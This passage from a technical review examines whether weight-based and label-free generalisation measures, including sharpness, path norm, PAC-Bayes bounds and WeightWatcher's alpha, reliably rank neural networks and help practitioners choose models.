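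Unlabelled target data have a similar limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers two targets with identical inputs but different labels. Any method that uses no target labels behaves the same way on both, so it cannot distinguish them, however many inputs it has. It needs an assumption that connects the target to the labelled source, for example that the rule assigning labels has stayed the same, or that only the proportions of the categories have changed.

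### Requirements for a useful metric

A metric has to take fewer resources to compute than testing the models would. It also has to rank the candidates by test error, at least within the group the practitioner is choosing from.

It should not change when the function stays the same. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, illustrate this with a two-layer ReLU network, $\phi(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$. For any positive number $b$,

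$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x) = (b^{-1}W_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bW_1x)$$

With $b = 10$, the eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ become 100 times larger and those of $W_2^\top W_2$ become 100 times smaller, but the network's outputs stay the same. A single layer's norm can therefore take any positive value without affecting the network's quality.

Multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing another's by the same factor leaves the average logarithm of the norms unchanged, because one layer's logarithm rises by as much as the other's falls. Mason-Williams and colleagues' claim that averaging over the layers does not help is therefore wrong for this measure, which Martin and colleagues use. But multiplying only the last layer by ten still raises the average, and it changes no classification. Alpha, the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues, depends only on their ratios, so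 neither rescaling changes it. Other changes to the weights could still alter alpha while leaving the function almost the same.

Finally, a metric should improve on what a small held-out set can show. If two models give different answers on a share $d$ of inputs, the standard error of the difference in their measured error rates on $n$ labelled examples is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 300 labels and disagreement on 5% of inputs, that is 1.3 percentage points, so the labels can usually detect a difference of about 2.5 points or more. A metric is useful to someone with those labels if it separates closer models, or shortens a list of candidates when running them all would cost too much.

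### Collecting a few hundred labels instead

The main objection to label-free metrics is that a practitioner would usually do better to label some target data. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested 13 label-free scores on medical images. They adapted models from a labelled source of images to an unlabelled one, in 11 combinations, and used the scores to choose among more than 80,000 saved checkpoints. On average, the best checkpoint had an accuracy of 84.5%, and the one picked by the best score had 78.2%. The second figure overstates what a practitioner could expect without target labels, because Xiong and colleagues used those labels to find out which score was best in each case.

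Choosing by accuracy on labelled images gave 74.8% with the smallest budget, five brain scans or 1% of the other datasets, and 79.5% with 25 scans or 5%. These results only partly support the objection, because 5% of the largest chest X-ray dataset is more than 1,300 images. For brain scans, choosing with 25 labels did worse in all five cases than averaging the predictions of many checkpoints selected without labels.

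Practitioners need far fewer labels to choose a model if they select the examples to label carefully. In Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, every candidate model classifies all the unlabelled examples. CODA uses their combined predictions as provisional labels to estimate which categories each model confuses. It then repeatedly selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and an expert labels it. In more than half of 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and in over 80% it needed fewer than 100. Earlier methods of this kind often needed several hundred to several thousand.

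These labels are good for choosing a model but not for estimating its error, because they are not a random sample. Deciding whether to deploy the model requires a separate set of randomly sampled labels. With 300 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is narrow enough to reject a poor model but not to certify a very low error rate.

Some label-free results are better. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital, with labels only from the old one. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, meaning that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Six models are too few to show that the method is reliable.

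Labels are the better default for a practitioner who has a clear task, a few candidate models and access to an expert. They help much less when nobody agrees on the right answer or when running each candidate costs thousands of dollars. Weight-based scores could be most useful for making a shortlist in such cases, and for finding a badly trained layer without running the model.

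## Testing whether a generalisation measure ranks networks correctly

Researchers test whether a score can produce a good shortlist by training many networks, computing the score for each and comparing its ranking with the measured test errors. The result depends heavily on which networks they train. If the networks differ in several settings at once, the rankings can agree mostly because the score tracks the effect of one setting, and this can hide its failure to track the effects of the others.

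### A six-network example

Suppose an engineer trains six networks, one for each combination of three depths and two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). All six fit the training data perfectly, so each network's test error equals its generalisation gap.

| Layers | Learning rate | Measure | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | high | 2 | 8% |
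| 4 | low | 3 | 14% |
| 4 | high | 4 | 12% |
| 8 | low | 5 | 18% |
| 8 | high | 6 | 16% |

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Six networks form 15 pairs. The measure correctly ranks the 12 pairs with different depths and incorrectly ranks the three that differ only in learning rate, so $\tau = (12-3)/15 = 0.6$. Spearman's rho is 0.83. Both values make the measure look good, but an engineer who has fixed the depth and uses the measure to choose a learning rate will pick the worse network every time.

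The remedy is to compute $\tau$ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting. In this example, $\tau$ is 1 when only depth varies and −1 when only learning rate varies, so the average is 0.

### Two large comparisons

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, proposed this average and called it $\Psi$. With $n$ settings,

$$\Psi = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi_i$$

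where $\psi_i$ is the average $\tau$ over all groups in which only setting $i$ varies. They give the example of a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and guesses when the depths are equal. In their experiments it would have a pooled $\tau$ of 0.36 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Three values of each gave 2,187 networks, trained on CIFAR-10. Repeating this five times and adding SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. Each run stopped at the same training loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test performance.

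They compared more than 40 measures, including these:

- *Sharpness* is high if a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, raises the training error to 10%. A *magnitude-aware* version scales the change to each weight's own size.
- The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along every path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves it unchanged.
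- The *PAC-Bayes measure* is a simplified PAC-Bayes bound. It depends on the length of the weight vector divided by the amount of random noise the weights tolerate.

| Measure | Pooled $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | depth, −0.91 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | depth, −0.91 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | learning rate, 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.36 | width, −0.09 |
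| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | dropout, −0.36 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | dropout, 0.15 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | width, 0.36 |

Magnitude-aware sharpness had the highest $\Psi$ of the measures shown, slightly above that of the true gap with added noise. The spectral-norm bound ranked networks worse than guessing would for all seven settings. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in these experiments, but a product of norms over the layers tends to grow with depth.

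*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, published in 2020, kept the method of changing one setting at a time but rejected the averaging. It compares 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in about 1.6 million ranking evaluations. The researchers took two configurations that differ in one setting, such as two layers against three, and trained ten networks of each from different random seeds. The *sign-error* is the share of network pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order. It equals $(1-\tau)/2$, so guessing gives 50%.

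They judged each measure by its highest sign-error in any setting. An average can hide the setting where a measure fails. For example, an average of 25% could mean that a measure is wrong a quarter of the time in every setting, or that it is always right in three settings and always wrong in a fourth. A theory meant to explain generalisation has to hold across the whole range it claims to cover.

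All 24 measures failed by this standard, because each was wrong for every pair of seeds on at least one change of setting. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some products of norms rose with more data in small, shallow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from three layers to four, but failed completely when it went from four to five. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 remained after the researchers discarded those where the difference in the gap was too small to measure reliably.

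The worst case is the right standard for a theory, but it is stricter than most practitioners need. An engineer who is only tuning the learning rate does not need a measure that works when depth changes. The sign-error for learning rate alone is more useful to that engineer than either summary.

Later proposals need the same scrutiny. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its new measure had the strongest correlation with the gap among the sharpness measures it compared. But the experiments set the measure's adjustable constant to the value that gave the highest correlation on the networks being tested. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tests a measure adapted from classical statistics. On four small networks, the measure's rank correlation with the gap ranged from −0.63 to 0.28. The correlation was high only for networks with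 many weights per training example, which behave almost like linear models during training.

### Measures that change when test error does not

A good measure should also stay roughly constant when generalisation does. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this by changing one training choice at a time and checking whether the measure changed a lot while test error changed little. They call a measure that fails this test *fragile*.

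ResNet-50 was trained on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test-error curves were nearly the same in all three cases.

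A possible reason comes from linear regression, where many weight vectors can fit the data exactly and the training method determines which one is found. Suppose the method finds the vector with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, for $p$ between 1 and 2, and we measure that vector's $\ell_r$ norm. As the amount of data grows, the measured norm keeps changing in one direction if $r < 2(p-1)$ and levels off if $r > 2(p-1)$. For $r = 1.5$, it keeps changing if $p = 2$ but levels off if $p = 1.5$. Zhang and Louis suggest that changing the optimiser of a deep network may have a similar effect, but they have not proved this.

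The path norm also kept changing after the training error reached zero. Under SGD, the error reached zero at about epoch 27 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the path norm then declined slowly. Under Adam, the error reached zero at about epoch 114, and the path norm kept rising. The usual training loss falls as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, so training can keep enlarging the network's scores after every answer is right. An engineer watching the path norm would see opposite trends in two runs with similar test error.

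The PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such choices, but for ResNet-50 with fixed training settings, its values were nearly identical on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors clearly differed. In one set-up trained with Adam, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of wrong labels increased. Switching to SGD raised it to between 12 and 13, a far larger change than the wrong labels had caused.

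Two networks with the same test error can still compute different functions, so these experiments leave some doubt about whether the measure should have changed. Another test removes that doubt by comparing networks that compute the same function. Some networks with normalisation layers are *scale-invariant*, meaning that multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number does not change any output. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a constant learning rate and weight decay computes the same function at every step as a second run, in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match. The second run's weights grow relative to the first's by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 1.0005, they are about 150 times larger after 10,000 steps. In experiments on MNIST, faster growth raised the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures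 by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost flat.

### How large the typical change is

The problem is usually smaller than the most dramatic examples suggest. Zhang and Louis also trained three architectures on two datasets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. For every pair of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, they calculated the difference in the logarithm of the measure, then took the median of these differences. The table converts their medians into ratios.

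| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, magnitude-aware | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, original | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

The path norm therefore typically changes by a factor of three, not a million. The enormous ratio for spectral norms is also weak evidence about how well they rank networks. Squaring any measure doubles its score on this test without changing the ranking, and multiplying the norms of 50 layers has a similar effect. For ResNet-50, using the geometric mean of the layers' norms instead would reduce the typical ratio to between about 3 and 5 and keep the networks in the same order. Judging a measure's ranking requires comparing its spread among networks with equal test error to its spread between good and bad networks,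 and the score does not include that comparison.

Nor is stability enough. The number of weights is perfectly stable, but it cannot distinguish two runs of the same network.

### Compression bounds, taken apart

Zhang and Louis also examined a compression bound published by Lotfi and others in 2022, among the tightest for image classifiers. They split the bound into the compressed network's training error and a penalty for its complexity. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the complexity penalty, before division by the number of examples, barely changed. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the compressed network already makes many mistakes on its training data.

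The flat complexity term is a minor objection, because the bound divides it by the number of examples, so the penalty still shrinks as data are added. A network compressed to a fixed size will also fit a larger training set less well. The high training error is a more serious problem, because the original network often has almost none.

### Measuring functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis compare these measures with a bound that Louis had developed earlier with Valle-Pérez. It does not use the trained weights. Let $P$ be the probability that a network with random weights labels all $m$ training examples correctly. For a task with two categories, draw a function at random from those that fit the training set, in proportion to how often random weights produce them. Its test error $\varepsilon$ satisfies

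$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln\frac1P + \ln m + \ln\frac1\delta + \ln\frac1{\delta'}}{m-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and at least $1-\delta'$ over the draw of the function.

With 10,000 examples and random labels, $P$ is typically no more than $2^{-10{,}000}$. The right-hand side is then at least about 0.69, so the bound is about 50% or higher, as it should be for labels with no pattern. If the labels follow a pattern that the architecture favours, $P$ is far larger. At $P = e^{-1000}$, with $\delta$ and $\delta'$ both 0.05, the bound is just under 10%.

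In the experiments, this bound rose smoothly as labels became more corrupted, and it ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. It also tracked test error when pixels were shuffled. When every image was shuffled the same way, test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%, as expected for a fully connected network, which treats pixels as an unordered list. When training and test images were shuffled differently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. In the same series of tests, the path norm of a ResNet-50 ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the training choices.

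The bound is stable, but it could only help someone choose an architecture, not a training run or a checkpoint. To estimate $P$, researchers replace the network with a Gaussian process, which describes networks of the same design in the limit of infinite width. The result depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for every optimiser, learning rate and checkpoint that fits the training set. It also leaves out *feature learning*, the way a real network changes its internal representation of the data during training, which can greatly affect how quickly error falls as data are added.

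### Objections to the fragility tests

The optimiser affects generalisation, and Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond to it when the learned function changes in a way that matters. They object to measures that change a lot while test error and predictions stay essentially the same. The scale-invariant twins support their objection, because the twins compute the same function by construction.

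Zhang and Louis say that they tested better-normalised versions of the measures and still found reversals. Crude normalisation may still explain part of the problem, because in their results the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure typically changed by about a tenth between runs with equal test error, whereas the original changed by about two thirds.

The third objection is that the Gaussian process may be stable only because it ignores things that matter in practice. Zhang and Louis accept this possibility and describe the bound as a calibration tool. If the bound stopped tracking the error on some task while a measure computed from the trained weights still tracked it, they would count that as evidence for the weight-based measure.

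### Correlation with the gap and choosing a model

A measure that is stable and correlates with the generalisation gap may still lead to choosing the wrong model. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on biological tasks, where the molecules or proteins of interest often differ from those in the validation data. They expected measures of the trained network to become more useful as validation became less reliable.

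In each repetition they trained 48 small networks with different settings and used several methods to pick one. Validation meant picking the network with the lowest error on held-out data resembling the training data. Their own measure, the "proxy", is based on the average squared activity of the hidden units on training examples. A curvature measure used the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, a common definition of sharpness. The table shows the median squared error on the deployment data after removing networks that had largely stopped working. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between validation error and deployment error.

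| Task | Agreement | Validation | Proxy | Curvature | Random pick | Best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility of new kinds of molecule | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Response to unseen drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Protein cores fitter than any in training | −0.10 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

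The proxy was not significantly better than validation on any of these tasks after correction for multiple comparisons. On the protein cores, validation was barely better than a random pick, and curvature did much worse than either. Among networks of one fixed design on that task, those with sharper minima had lower deployment error (rank correlation −0.76).

With learning rate, width and depth held constant, the proxy carried some information about the gap on the five molecular tasks, where their rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.35. On the protein cores the correlation was −0.30, so choosing the network with the lowest proxy tended to select one with a larger gap. Even a correct ranking of the gaps can favour the worse model, as with models A and B earlier.

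Combining the proxy with validation did not solve the problem. In the planned analysis of four tasks, it significantly improved results on three but significantly worsened them on the protein-core task, where validation alone worked least well. With the failed networks removed, only the improvement on fat solubility and the harm on protein cores remained significant.

Those failed networks had made the proxy look good on the amylase task. With them included, the proxy beat validation in all 20 repetitions. The network it typically chose had 99.8% of its hidden units permanently switched off and gave almost the same prediction for every protein. Its proxy value was very low because it had so little activity. Its squared error of 1.145 matched that of always predicting the training average, which on this task was lower than the error of most working networks. But it could not rank the proteins,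 which is what a biologist would need.

The study covers only small networks with fixed input features. Without a validation set, choosing by training error and the proxy together gave a lower median error than choosing by training error alone on all four tasks tried. This result is encouraging, but the study did not test it further.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, report better results for sharpness on images. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used various measures to choose the one with the smallest gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images. They scored each choice by its *normalised regret*:

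$$\frac{\text{gap of the chosen network} - \text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap} - \text{smallest gap}}$$

In the six-network example, the network that the measure ranks first has 10% error. Errors range from 8% to 18%, so the regret is (10 − 8)/(18 − 8) = 0.2. This is fairly low because the measure correctly ranks networks that differ in depth.

Across 26 sets of candidates, the average regret was 0.13 to 0.14 for two versions of sharpness, 0.18 for accuracy on ordinary validation images and 0.39 for a random pick. The uncertainty intervals for sharpness and validation overlap widely, and the sets share many networks. The main analysis kept only networks with a very low training loss, a filter Nakai and colleagues had not planned in advance. This filter limits every candidate's training error to about 1.4%, so ranking by generalisation gap should give nearly the same order as ranking by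 test error. Reliability again depended on the setting. For one architecture, many measures were no better than guessing when the learning rate changed, but did much better when weight decay changed.

### An audit procedure

Someone who wants to use a measure can test it on networks similar to those they will have to choose between:

1. **Fix the measure first.** Write down its formula, any adjustable constants and whether a low value is good. Do this before looking at test errors.
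2. **Train a grid of networks.** Three learning rates, three weight decays, two optimisers and three random seeds make 54 runs. Record training error, validation error and test error for each.
3. **Look for failed networks.** Check for constant predictions and for hidden units that never switch on. Run the audit with and without these networks.
4. **Score each setting separately.** Compare runs that differ in one setting, and calculate the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order by test error. Leave out differences that could be noise. With 2,000 labelled test examples and two networks that disagree on 10% of them, that means differences below about 1.4 percentage points.
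5. **Test for fragility.** Find runs with nearly equal test error and check that the measure varies much less among them than across the whole grid. Continue a few runs after training error reaches zero, and see whether the measure drifts while test error stays flat. Then corrupt some of the training labels, or switch to a harder dataset, and check that the measure gets worse.
6. **Let the measure choose.** Calculate the regret in test error of its choice, and compare it with choosing by validation error, by training error, by number of weights and at random. Use separate labelled examples for validation and for the final test errors, and give validation only as many labels as would be affordable in practice. If the measure does not beat it, spend the effort on labels instead.

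## Computing a quality score from the weights alone

Someone who downloads a model without any data can still examine its weights. The best-known quality scores based on weights alone come from *heavy-tailed self-regularisation theory*, which Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have developed since 2018. According to the theory, training changes the eigenvalues of each layer's weights in a characteristic way, and the shape of the spectrum indicates how well the layer has learned. Martin's WeightWatcher software computes the scores.

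### From a weight matrix to alpha

A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$. The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are the squares of the factors by which $W$ stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions, so a large eigenvalue belongs to a direction that the layer amplifies strongly. Martin and colleagues turn these eigenvalues into a score in five steps:

1. Take the weight matrix of each layer. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, has one matrix for each position in the filter, so a 3×3 filter gives nine.
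2. Compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which make up the weight spectrum.
3. Choose the value $\lambda_{\min}$ at which the upper tail starts, and ignore all smaller eigenvalues.
4. Fit a power law to the tail, in which the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the layer's alpha.
5. Average alpha over the layers.

A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. For $n$ tail eigenvalues, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is

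$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

Suppose the tail contains the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8. Their logarithms are 0, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.56, so alpha is 1 + 5/4.56, or about 2.1.

The result depends on where the tail starts. WeightWatcher tries different starting points and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest difference, at any point in the tail, between the share of tail eigenvalues below it and the share the fitted power law predicts.

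| Tail starts at | Eigenvalues in the tail | Alpha | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.36 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.44 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.89 | 0.50 |

The software would start this tail at 1. With so few eigenvalues the estimate is very rough, with a standard error of about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt n$, or 0.5 here. With 500 eigenvalues it would be 0.05, but that figure doesn't include uncertainty about where the tail starts. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of the image classifier VGG19 for which two very different starting points fit almost equally well.

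Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. Alpha stays at 2.1, because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. *Weighted alpha* also takes the size of the largest eigenvalue into account:

$$\hat\alpha = \alpha\,\log_{10}\lambda_{\max}$$

In the example it rises from 2.1 × 0.90 = 1.9 to 2.1 × 2.90 = 6.1. A model's weighted alpha is an average over its layers that gives more weight to layers with large eigenvalues.

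This sensitivity to scale can mislead, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can leave its function unchanged. Suppose two consecutive layers have alphas of 2 and 4. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 raises the first layer's weighted alpha by 4 and lowers the second's by 8, so their average falls by 2.

### Why a heavy tail might indicate learning

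Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts their spectrum. If a weight matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and its weights have variance 1, nearly all the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by the number of rows will lie between 0 and 4. With 4,000 rows, nearly all will lie between 0.25 and 2.25. These eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has sharp edges and no heavy tail. Independent weights of ordinary size are very unlikely to produce an eigenvalue far beyond the upper edge.

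Martin and Hinrichs describe how spectra depart from this shape. When a matrix has a few correlations, a handful of large eigenvalues separate from the rest, which still look random. In well-trained layers of large networks, the upper part of the spectrum usually stretches into a long tail with no clear edge.

A matrix can also have a heavy-tailed spectrum because some individual weights are extremely large. Trained weights usually follow a distribution close to the Laplace distribution, which has few extreme values, so Martin and Hinrichs attribute the tail to correlations between weights. WeightWatcher can check this by shuffling the entries of the matrix, which keeps every weight but destroys the correlations, and measuring how much the spectrum changes.

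A stronger claim in the theory is that the correlations reflect useful patterns in the data. Physical systems with correlations at many scales often produce power laws, and under the theory a good network should also capture patterns at many scales. Martin and colleagues suggest that these patterns might link groups of pixels at different distances in an image, or different parts of a sentence in text. They acknowledge that "scale" is less precise here than in physics.

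A heavy tail is good evidence that the weights have moved away from independent random values, but much weaker evidence that the change helps on new data. Memorising wrong labels also requires correlated weights. Martin and Hinrichs themselves warn that noisy labels can make alpha misleadingly small.

### What counts as a good alpha

The literature gives several ranges.

| Source | Range | Meaning |
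|---|---|---|
| First studies, including AlexNet and Inception v3 | 1.5 to 5 | Contained nearly all the layers |
| Martin and colleagues | 2 to 4 | Expected in well-trained networks, with values near 2 linked to better generalisation |
| Martin and Hinrichs | 2 to 6 | Expected in the best models, with 2 ideal and lower values a sign of overfitting |

Both papers treat values well above 6 as a sign of an under-trained layer or a poor fit.

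The ranges partly reflect what the estimator can measure. According to Martin and colleagues, it works very well for alpha between 2 and 4 and is less precise elsewhere. An estimate above 6 shows that alpha is large, but not how large. The range from 2 to 6 also excludes few layers, since Martin and Hinrichs find that 80 to 90% of layers in large, well-trained networks fall within it. Their experiments with random heavy-tailed matrices also show that the fitted alpha can depend strongly on the ratio of rows to columns, so layers of different shapes may need different standards.

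A power law has infinite variance when its exponent is 3 or below, and an infinite mean when it is 2 or below. Martin and Hinrichs therefore use the wrong threshold when they justify the boundary at 2 by infinite variance. A real layer also has a finite number of eigenvalues, so their mean and variance are always finite. The case for 2 as the ideal value has to rest on observations of trained networks or on a theory of learning.

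### Deriving the scores from a theory of learning

Martin and Hinrichs propose such a theory, called SETOL ("semi-empirical theory of learning"). It starts from the student–teacher model of statistical mechanics. If student and teacher are both linear and their weight vectors $s$ and $t$ have length 1, the student's average error is $1-R$, where $R = s\cdot t$ is their overlap.

SETOL extends this calculation to a layer of a real network:

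1. Replace the two vectors with matrices. The teacher $T$ is the trained layer under study, and the students $S$ are all the matrices that resemble it. With $N$ rows, the overlap becomes $R = S^\top T/N$. The layer's squared quality, $Q^2$, is the average over students of the sum of the squared entries of $R$.
2. Keep only the directions with large eigenvalues, on the assumption that they contain everything that generalises.
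3. Average over the students' correlation matrices, $SS^\top/N$, instead of over the students themselves. This change adds a term to the calculation, which disappears if the eigenvalues in the retained part multiply to 1, or equivalently if $\sum\ln\lambda_i = 0$.
4. Apply a known result about integrals over large random matrices. It gives $Q^2 = \sum_i G(\lambda_i)$, where $G$ is a function calculated from the shape of the spectrum.
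5. Choose a mathematical model for that shape and work out $G$.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian noise, the activation functions are linear and the layers are independent of each other. Between steps 3 and 4 it also assumes that two terms are statistically independent, which Martin and Hinrichs say they do purely for mathematical convenience. They can, however, check the condition $\sum\ln\lambda_i = 0$ on real layers once they have fixed the scale of the weights. They report that it holds best when alpha is close to 2, both in a small network trained on handwritten digits and in large pretrained models.

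The most consequential assumption is in the first step. In the original model, the teacher defines the correct answers, so agreeing with it means being right. SETOL instead uses the trained network as the teacher, even though that network makes mistakes. The overlap measures how well similar networks would agree with the trained network, and SETOL uses this to estimate how well the trained network does on new data.

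Alpha enters the theory only at the end. In one model, $Q^2$ is roughly proportional to the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, when the spectrum has an alpha of 2. Martin and Hinrichs note that heavier tails usually come with a larger $\lambda_{\max}$, and for illustration they set $\log_{10}\lambda_{\max}$ proportional to $1/\alpha$. The link between quality and alpha is therefore an observed tendency added to the theory rather than derived from it.

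For very heavy tails, another model gives $\log Q^2 \approx (\alpha-1)\log\lambda_{\max}$, which resembles weighted alpha. Under this formula, a higher value means a better layer, but earlier work found lower weighted alphas in better models. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the earlier work scaled the matrices so that $\lambda_{\max}$ was below 1 and its logarithm negative, though they have not rigorously checked this. Their explanation does not fit the language model GPT, because Martin and colleagues report largest eigenvalues of roughly 10 to 100 in most of its layers.

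### The 2021 study of pretrained models

The scores' reputation rests more on a study of published models than on this derivation. Martin and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2021) computed scores for hundreds of pretrained networks and compared them with accuracies that others had reported. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between each score and accuracy for four series of image classifiers. Lower scores are meant to indicate better models, so a $\tau$ of −1 is perfect. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for both norms the score is the logarithm of the norm, averaged over the layers.

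| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

These correlations are very high, but weighted alpha clearly beats both norms only in the series of 19. The other series are small, and four models can be ranked in only 24 ways. The models within a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones tend to be more accurate. Counting layers also ranks the five ResNets perfectly. These results therefore can't show whether weighted alpha would help someone choose between networks of the same depth.

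Plain alpha ranked models within a series less well than weighted alpha did. Martin and colleagues recommend it instead for distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones and for finding weak layers. They also advise caution in comparing different architectures, because alpha changes across the layers differently in each. In the deepest ResNet-1K model, alpha stays near 2 until close to the final layers. In VGG networks it rises from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers, and in DenseNets it varies erratically and reaches about 8.

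The study's summary of its wider results is less informative. It covers 108 networks from 17 architectures, but includes only architectures for which the scores correlated positively with test error, so it cannot show how often the scores fail. It also reports a mean of about 3.9 for both $R^2$ and Kendall's $\tau$, which is impossible because neither can exceed 1.

### GPT and GPT-2

Comparing two early OpenAI language models shows why Martin and colleagues use both versions of alpha. GPT and GPT-2 Small have the same architecture and number of layers, but GPT-2 Small was trained on more and better data and writes much better text.

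Weighted alpha wrongly ranks GPT (7.0) as better than GPT-2 Small (9.6). Many of GPT's layers have unusually small largest eigenvalues, which Martin and colleagues call *scale collapse*, and this lowers its weighted alpha. Plain alpha, which ignores scale, ranks the two models correctly. It reaches 12 in some GPT layers, but never exceeds 6 in GPT-2 Small, where it is also lower on average.

The comparison reverses among the larger GPT-2 models, where weighted alpha tracks model size better than average alpha does. Weighted alpha falls from 9.7 for GPT-2 Medium to 7.7 for Large and 7.2 for XL, as it should if the larger models are better, although Small's 9.6 is slightly below Medium's score when it should be above it. Average alpha hardly changes, at 3.82 for Medium, 3.97 for Large and 3.81 for XL.

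Someone choosing between these models would therefore need plain alpha to reject the poorly trained one and weighted alpha to rank the rest. But they would have to know which models were well trained before they could tell which score to trust.

### Results for translation and other language tasks

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of weight-based scores on language models. They trained 360 transformers on WMT14, a collection of translated texts, while varying the amount of data, model size and training settings. They also used 51 pretrained models from eight families, including BERT, GPT-2 and ALBERT. They checked whether each score could rank models trained with the best settings, checkpoints of a single training run, and models trained with different settings.

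Scores based on the shape of the spectrum, such as alpha, tracked test performance more consistently than scores based on the size of the weights. None of the measures that need data predicted test error satisfactorily. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the experiment varied much else besides depth.

It also raises doubts about the power law itself. Many curves look like power laws over a limited range, so Yang and colleagues fitted two alternatives. One was a pure exponential, and the other was a power law with an exponential cut-off:

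$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\beta}e^{-b\lambda}$$

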